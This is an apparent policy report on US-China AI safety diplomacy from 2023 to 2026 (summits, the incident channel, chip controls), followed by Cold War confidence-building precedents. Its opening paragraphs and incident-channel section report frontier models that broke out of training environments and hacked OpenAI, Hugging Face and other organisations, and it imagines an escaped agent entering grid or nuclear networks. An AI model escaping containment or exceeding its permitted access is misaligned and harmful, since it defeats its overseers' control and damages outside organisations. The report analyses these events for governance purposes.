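In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund also lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that went beyond the intended scope of safety tests.

These incidents show that the same kind of problem can occur in both countries, but not that it is equally common or serious in each. Three of the four companies are American, but that may be because American companies have more capable models, run more tests or look harder for failures. A short list of Chinese incidents is therefore not good evidence that Chinese models are safer.

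We also can't tell whether competition caused the break-outs. OpenAI had not been monitoring every internal run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on its frontier training runs and the models its staff were using, which it considered the greatest risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that the company's expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A company in a hurry has a reason to avoid that extra computing. But OpenAI may simply have misjudged where the danger was, which a company without competitors could also have done.

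OpenAI's response is the clearest case of a leading developer slowing down on its own. Right after the attack, it stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. Within weeks it had early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests. In mid-August many Astra experiments were still waiting for more secure systems.

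On 23 September Sam Altman told the UN Security Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past", and promised that OpenAI would do so again. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said being in a race was no reason for rash decisions. Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is trapped in a race. Anthropic announced its own slowdown the same month, seven months after dropping its pledge to pause.

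In February Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. The slowdowns don't quite prove him wrong, because OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks and an embarrassing attack on another company had put it under pressure that a written policy would not have created. Two weeks is less than a tenth of a six-month lead over China, so Chinese companies had little chance to catch up. Google and Anthropic were much closer to OpenAI, and it accepted a delay anyway, which is evidence against the strong claim that competition makes caution impossible. We can't tell whether it would have waited longer without competitors.

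Companies can also have selfish reasons to favour caution. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies would find it easiest to satisfy a system of extensive testing and verification. Some competitors disagreed with the companies that favoured caution, and Roytburg gives Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as an example. A developer in California that refuses to slow down can put as much pressure on OpenAI as one in Beijing.

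### Safeguards that grew during the race

Anthropic's stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons are an earlier example of caution under competition. The company turned them on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It kept the protections anyway, though they sometimes block legitimate requests and annoy customers. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like its original voluntary policy.

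After Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, eleven other companies adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. Some have since extended theirs, including Google DeepMind (2025), which sharpened its definitions of the most serious threats in September 2025 and added a new set of capability levels to track in April 2026.

The written policies are weaker than their number suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says they "have weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. That timing suggests regulation had some effect. A legal deadline also applies to competitors, so a company that meets it has less reason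 to worry that caution will put it behind.

### Regulation in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has tried to prevent new AI rules. According to the Center for AI Safety, it pressed Republican lawmakers in Utah to drop an AI safety bill. In September 2026 Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). But his administration has also begun reviewing frontier models before release.

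That review is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, because a government that cared only about speed would not want officials to examine American models before customers could use them. The review is nominally voluntary, and the German Marshall Fund notes that no formal federal AI legislation backs it. Companies may still find it hard to refuse a government that can help or hurt them in many other ways. But officials can quietly relax an informal review, so it is a weaker safeguard than a law that applied the same test to everyone.

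Rivalry with China only partly explains deregulation. The Utah bill, for example, was meant to protect children as well as reduce cyber risks, and protecting children has little to do with which country builds the most capable model. Companies would have reasons to resist costly rules even if China had no AI industry. California and New York passed laws on frontier models despite the argument about China. These laws drew on the companies' own frameworks, and California requires developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks.

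The Chinese government has been more willing to issue binding rules, but they mostly deal with other dangers. It has regulated algorithms, deepfakes and AI companions, and has banned AI partners for minors. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* adds that the government still encourages companion services in principle. The same newsletter describes a 90-page report by one of China's main standards bodies on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The report lists eleven threats and focuses on practical ones such as data leaks, but it also suggests limits on what agents may do and ways for people to intervene. It is research that could lead to standards but does not bind companies.

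On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This is evidence that competition with the United States has not made Beijing unwilling to regulate. But China can restrict companion apps without slowing its most capable models, and a plan to legislate does not yet require any developer to hold back a model. A law that included the red lines missing from the 2024 commitments would be much stronger evidence that Beijing is willing to give up some speed for safety.

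## The record of US-China government talks, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at five summits between November 2023 and November 2026, and their officials held two known rounds of talks in between. These meetings have produced a shared statement about nuclear weapons, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding about military AI that only American officials have described in public. None of the three requires either country to develop AI more slowly.

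### Geneva and Lima under Biden

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping opened the official talks on 15 November 2023, when they met in Woodside, California. The White House said talks between the governments would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two countries wanted to discuss opportunities as well as risks. The governments took six months to arrange their first meeting on AI.

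The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

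Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024). But it produced no joint statement, shared project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which compares the meeting to setting up the table for later talks. In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed a second round, but it never took place.

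Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later.

The Lima statement required little change from the United States, because its 2022 nuclear policy already promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been urging China to make a similar commitment, so getting Xi's agreement was progress. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the AI systems that might warn a leader of an incoming attack. A president who relied on a false warning from such a system would still meet the standard of human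 control that Biden and Xi agreed on. The statement also gave neither country a way to check what the other had built.

### The gap and the Beijing summit

The two governments held no official AI dialogue in 2025. They spent much of the year fighting a tariff war and then negotiating a truce, which Trump and Xi confirmed in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The truce did not immediately lead them to resume AI talks.

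Some prominent people in China wanted official talks to resume. AI Safety in China reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Just before Trump visited Beijing in May, People's Daily described AI safety as a challenge the two countries shared, like climate change.

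American officials also had a new reason to talk. By May, frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, as the research organisation Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted just before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Carnegie expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

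Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Each side described the dialogue's purpose differently. Bessent said the talks would look for best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the benefit of the whole world, but did not mention terrorists or criminals.

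Each of these aims conflicts with something the other country wants to protect. Turning Bessent's aim into a firm rule could threaten the business of Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. China's aim of promoting development raises the question of why Washington restricts chip sales. The two governments could agree to start a dialogue without settling either issue.

The two governments continued to confront each other while they prepared for the summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces. It also sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing told companies not to comply. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of stealing American frontier AI on an "industrial"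 scale. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" to Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, in New York on 20 September. The mechanism would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). The negotiators did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

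Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Some news coverage shortened this to the "first dialogue on AI", which overlooks the earlier meeting in Geneva. Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva meeting, whereas a finance minister and a trade negotiator led the one in New York.

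This arrangement means an AI proposal can reach Trump and Xi within days, because Bessent and He report directly to them and meet often. But it also makes the AI talks depend on the trade relationship. In September the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months, according to WPLG's *The Latest* (2026), so a quarrel over tariffs early in 2027 could disrupt both sets of talks. Neither Bessent nor He specialises in testing AI models, so they would need to bring in people who do.

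Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders had to discuss trade, Taiwan and a war in Iran as well as AI. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and added, "That is China's position also." Roytburg reported that a few hours later Xi stood beside Trump and said AI's development must always remain "under human control". The remarks are compatible, since Xi did not call for any particular rule, but they gave very different impressions of what China wanted.

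The governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes the two texts together. They are almost identical:

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
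| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. Both texts refer to AI in general, so they differ only in the name they use.

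The difference between "by" and "in" November is also small, but it made the deadline less clear. A session in October would have met the American deadline, which was "by" November, but not a deadline of "in" November.

Neither text defines an incident or commits the governments to negotiate anything, and an agreement to "exchange views" is a minimal commitment. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, puts the AI agreement seventh, between cooperation on illegal drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. It also says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum, which is separate from the AI channel, could help in a confrontation between ships or aircraft.

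The wording of the two accounts hints at a wider disagreement. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September visit describes a "fair and reciprocal" relationship. The first item on the Chinese list puts "respect" before fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials have long used "respect" to mean, among other things, that the United States should not hold back China's development, which would include its AI industry.

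### Shenzhen, November 2026

The next summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the countries would compete and their interests would not always coincide.

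After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), which cited Reuters. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Trump's positions are consistent if he was willing to make a limited agreement with China but not to accept worldwide rules.

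Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". But he also said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes all three remarks.

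If the agreement requires humans to be involved in any military decision, a drone could not choose and attack a truck by itself. If it covers only the launch of major operations, a commander could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. The leaders probably meant something closer to the narrower version, because both armed forces are developing autonomous weapons and neither has announced any plan to give them up.

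The understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it seems to require less. Bessent spoke of human involvement rather than the human control the leaders spoke of in Lima, and an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved without having much control. The evidence for the new understanding is also weaker, because no Chinese official appears to have publicly confirmed Bessent's account, whereas both governments published the Lima statement. Xi's earlier remarks about human control make it plausible that he agreed to something similar.

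There is no public record of a separate session of the new AI dialogue in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as upcoming. The governments may have counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it. Neither government has published a shared testing method, a list of participants, rules for the incident channel, or the best practices that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange.

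### What the incident channel lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks, but so far the two governments have only agreed to create it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the governments would tell each other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

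If a model belonging to an American company escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese power grid, a warning would depend on four steps. The company would have to notice, and then tell the American government. The government would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report. Someone in Beijing would have to receive the message and pass it to people who could act on it. If each step had an 80% chance of working in time, and the chances were independent, the warning would succeed only about 41% of the time.

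The first two steps depend on companies. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1987 to exchange messages about arms control. Each government reported on its own missiles and tests, so it already had the information. Frontier AI is controlled by private companies, and the American government has few independent ways to test and monitor it. The public learned of some of the 2026 break-outs only because companies reported them, in some cases months later. A channel between governments would have carried no warning of those incidents when they happened.

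Al-Sayed, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, therefore thinks that such a channel would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. That goes a little too far, because companies sometimes report incidents voluntarily, and a government that detected an attack on its own networks might use the channel to ask the other government for an explanation. But a company that fears lawsuits or a fall in its share price has a reason to delay reporting, so a legal duty to report quickly would make the channel much more useful.

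Open models also complicate incident warnings. Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving "its models", EconoTimes reported. But if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and attacks an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know. The two governments would have to decide whether the country that produced a model is responsible for reporting its misuse by others.

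The government that receives an alert also has to decide whether to believe it. If Washington says that a model entered a Chinese network by accident, Chinese officials may suspect that American spies sent it there and are using the channel as cover. Evidence such as the model's activity logs could help convince them, but the logs would also show them how the model works and how the company monitors it. The governments have not said whether either could ask for such evidence or demand that the other shut a model down.

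Beijing also has a record of ignoring such lines in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would help by letting officials learn how the system works while little is at stake.

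Even a basic channel could prevent an AI incident from escalating to nuclear war. Al-Sayed points out that some military networks carry ordinary communications and orders for nuclear forces. If an escaped AI agent broke into one of them, the victim could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. American nuclear policy suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with severe strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. In such a crisis, a prompt and believable message could be more useful than years of general discussion. She adds that even agreeing on a standard message format would make officials think through technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

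A channel for reporting incidents can reduce the chance that an accident leads to war, but it leaves each company free to build more powerful models as quickly as before.

### How rivalry affected the talks

The rivalry affected the talks partly through the people each government sent. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the failure in Geneva partly to a mismatch between political and technical representatives. A diplomat who can repeat a government's position on chip controls may be unable to discuss how to test a model for hacking ability with a scientist, who may in turn lack permission to promise anything. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts.

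It is also unclear which organisations should work together. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate models and have enough authority to sustain an agreement. In the United States, CAISI can test models but cannot make commitments on behalf of the armed forces. In China, several ministries and research institutes share responsibility for AI safety. According to the article, developing a set of overlapping arrangements will take at least one or two years, and these would probably cover cybersecurity and biological weapons first and might cover loss of control later.

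Chip controls have been present in the background of every meeting. The table shows when the main American decisions fell.

| Chip decision | Nearest AI talks |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: Washington tightens its controls | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks four weeks later |
| 2 December 2024: Washington restricts advanced memory chips | The Lima statement was 16 days earlier |
| April 2025: Washington restricts Nvidia's H20 chip, then relents in July | None |
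| 8 December 2025: Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 | The Beijing summit is five months later |
| 16 November 2026: Washington restricts advanced chips and remote access to them | The Shenzhen summit is three days later |

The November 2026 restrictions covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that they came before the summit. Xi still met Trump and, according to Bessent, agreed to the understanding on military AI. Biden's restrictions of October 2023 didn't prevent an agreement either. Easing controls in 2025 was not enough to restart the talks quickly.

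This is evidence against the claim that export controls make dialogue impossible. But there have been only a few meetings, and leaders plan summits months ahead and dislike cancelling them. China could respond to new controls less visibly, for instance by sending officials with no authority or delaying the next session. No November session is on record, which could reflect such a response or an ordinary delay.

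Experts disagree about whether Washington should offer China access to chips in exchange for cooperation on AI safety. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* sets out several views. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls alongside deeper safety talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant, replies that China will be less willing to hold technical talks if the United States publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks.

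Mallaby's exchange would give China a reason to accept burdensome safety promises, which nothing in the current talks does. Xi wanted looser chip controls in September, so Washington had something to offer. But China would keep the chips even if it later broke its promises. Washington could reduce this risk by approving sales in stages, but it would first need a reliable way to check that China was complying.

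The H200 may also be a weaker incentive than it seems. Bessent said in November that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because the country was building its own chip industry. More powerful chips would be a stronger incentive, but Trump had taken what Bessent called a "very firm line" against selling them. Keeping chips out of the talks is therefore easier for now. This allowed the two sides to discuss the incident channel, but it also limits the talks to steps that each would take without a concession in return.

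Both governments may also fear that openness about safety would reveal their weaknesses. A useful report of a break-out would describe what the model could do and which defences failed. An adversary could use this to judge how advanced the model was and to plan an attack on the company that built it. Sharing a test for dangerous abilities carries a similar risk, because the test may show which attacks its designers worry about most. This explanation for the two governments' vague agreements is an inference, since neither has publicly given it as a reason, but the American accusations of model theft make it likely. Before the Beijing summit, a White House memorandum discussed by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance called on agencies and companies to share intelligence about Chinese distillation. Officials trying to stop China from copying American models will be reluctant to explain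 in detail how those models fail.

Domestic politics adds to the pressure, at least in the United States. Two days before he met Xi in September, Trump told the UN that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His administration also criticised AI companies for exaggerating the danger of human extinction. Bessent could still propose a warning system because it would not restrict American companies, but a limit on their models would have been much harder to defend. Congress was also moving towards confrontation. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a House committee advanced a bill around the time of the Beijing summit that would press for tighter controls on technology for China.

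A scandal at Nvidia made concessions even harder in November. The New York Times had reported that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. But he and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had publicly disagreed over chip restrictions after the scandal, and any official who proposed selling China better chips that month would have faced awkward questions.

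Outsiders can see much less of the politics in Beijing. The Chinese government has promoted itself as the more cooperative power, and in July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg notes that Xi's language about human control let Beijing look responsible while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach. Xi can gain from this contrast without accepting any limit on Chinese companies.

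### Why the talks resumed

The two governments resumed talks in 2026 although relations had improved little, so better relations can only partly explain why they did. They had already calmed their trade war at a meeting in October 2025, but that meeting did not produce an AI dialogue. The sanctions and accusations of theft around the Beijing summit show that they could agree to talk while openly hostile.

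Changes in the technology fit the timing better. Between the Busan and Beijing meetings, AI models became good enough at finding security flaws that the US treasury secretary worried about the banks. Over the summer, models from both countries broke out of tests, and OpenAI's also attacked another company, which gave officials real examples of the danger. Tsinghua CISS also sees growing agreement on safety between leading developers in the two countries. This could have made it easier for their governments to discuss the subject, although in September Trump was still dismissing calls for stronger guardrails.

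The regular summits gave officials a chance to act on these worries. Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026, and governments like to have something to announce each time. An AI dialogue was a convenient choice because neither side had to give up money, territory or its position in the AI race. Trump's confidence may also have helped, since it is easier to offer a rival talks when you think you are ahead. When Bessent explained the plan for talks in May, he called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI.

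These explanations lead to different predictions. If fear of the technology was the main reason, a serious incident in 2027 should push the governments towards firmer commitments, such as shared tests or mandatory reports. If they mostly wanted an announcement for each summit, the talks will probably continue as long as they require little, and stop when one side proposes something that would slow its own companies down. The record fits both explanations, because neither government has yet made such a proposal. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but AsiaOne reports that tariffs are the main unfinished business for that meeting.

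## Safety cooperation between earlier rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several ways to prevent accidents during the four decades they spent preparing for a war that would have destroyed them both. Many of these were confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's actions without limiting their weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, puts the new AI dialogue and incident channel in the same category. The Cold War is therefore a better guide to what such a channel could achieve than to whether rivals would slow AI development together.

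### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what he intended. After the crisis, both governments feared a war that neither wanted.

Earlier arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union had failed because the two sides saw different dangers and had different goals. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the idea of a direct communications link had also come up in 1958, without success. The United States formally proposed one two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed the agreement in June. It was their first bilateral arms control agreement, and it did not require either side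 to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

The hotline was a telegraph link, though many people imagine a red telephone. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes a 10,000-mile cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, did not use the hotline in the tense weeks before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, but they exchanged twenty messages on it during the war while arranging a ceasefire. Johnson tried to reassure Kosygin that he also wanted to restrain Israel. On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving American warships closer to Syria. Miller concludes that at this point the hotline made the crisis worse. Later American leaders also used it to apply pressure. Jimmy Carter said he sent the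 toughest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

A hotline can therefore deliver a threat as quickly as a reassurance. Even so, the two countries kept it running and added satellite links, fax and eventually email, which suggests both found it useful. In 1971 they also agreed to use it in certain situations, such as giving notice of missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. The AI incident channel still lacks rules of this kind.

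### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. This was in America's own interest, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have started a war that killed millions of Americans.

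Explaining how to protect a weapon risked revealing how the weapon worked, but Bucknall and colleagues write that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information. The United States shared the designs on its own initiative, without a treaty, and did not need a Soviet promise to make this worthwhile.

This is a good example of why the leader in a technology might help a rival. It is weaker evidence that such help works, because the rival might not install a design it receives, and the United States had no inspectors who could check.

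### Rules for warships

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft flew dangerously close and made threatening passes. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian David Winkler attributed these incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy, the Vietnam War and the two fleets operating near each other. A collision could have killed sailors and led to a confrontation neither government had planned.

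The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's visit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required ships to avoid collisions and barred them from simulating attacks on each other. It also required the navies to report incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies and to meet every year to review how well it was working.

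The US and Soviet navies still wanted to watch each other, so their agreement on incidents at sea allowed surveillance from a safe distance. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. Excluding some of the navies' most secret operations helped the negotiators reach a deal.

Historians disagree about how much the agreement achieved. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. A review of Winkler's history, *Incidents at Sea*, credits the agreement with contributing considerably to "the Cold War staying cold". Another reviewer, Bogart (2018), thinks it lessened world tensions, but points out that Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972.

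In *Beyond Competition*, Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, studied American records of the negotiations and found that both governments cared more about their strategic and tactical aims than about solving a shared problem. He concludes that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension.

Lehman and Zhang could both be right, because ships can collide less often while their governments remain just as hostile. But the agreement may not explain all of the fall in incidents, because American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one of the causes Winkler identified.

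The 1972 agreement also had a political drawback. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that the agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige by treating it as the US Navy's equal, and that a similar deal would do the same for China's navy. Washington later signed a maritime agreement with Beijing that borrowed many of the 1972 provisions. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it left out the signals that American and Soviet captains had used to tell each other what they were about to do.

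### A joint experiment on nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it for years because they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to use seismic readings, which measure ground shaking and can be taken from far away. The United States preferred CORRTEX, which estimates an explosion's size from how fast its shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. US officials considered CORRTEX more accurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, but it required foreign equipment at the test site.

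The two governments decided to try both methods. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both countries took measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* reported that the first test, in Nevada on 17 August, cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. The second took place at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. President Ronald Reagan said that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

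The experiment helped the two sides agree on verification, and they ratified the treaty in 1990. Some of the scientists thought getting to know each other mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists.

Politics mattered too. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Scientists could resolve the technical dispute once both leaders wanted a solution, but by then the treaty had been stalled for more than a decade.

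### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers then removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

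Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, only months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. An officially civilian organisation did some of the work.

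Western governments learned much more in 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but talks on access to the military laboratories had collapsed by 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

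American agencies may have made the violation worse by using a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested the deception may have led Soviet officials to produce more anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg testified that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The deception could have increased anthrax production without causing the violation, but Soviet documents do not settle the question.

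Inspections would have made cheating harder and might have helped the United States prove that it had stopped. But a state determined to keep its weapons would probably have refused to sign a treaty that required inspections.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

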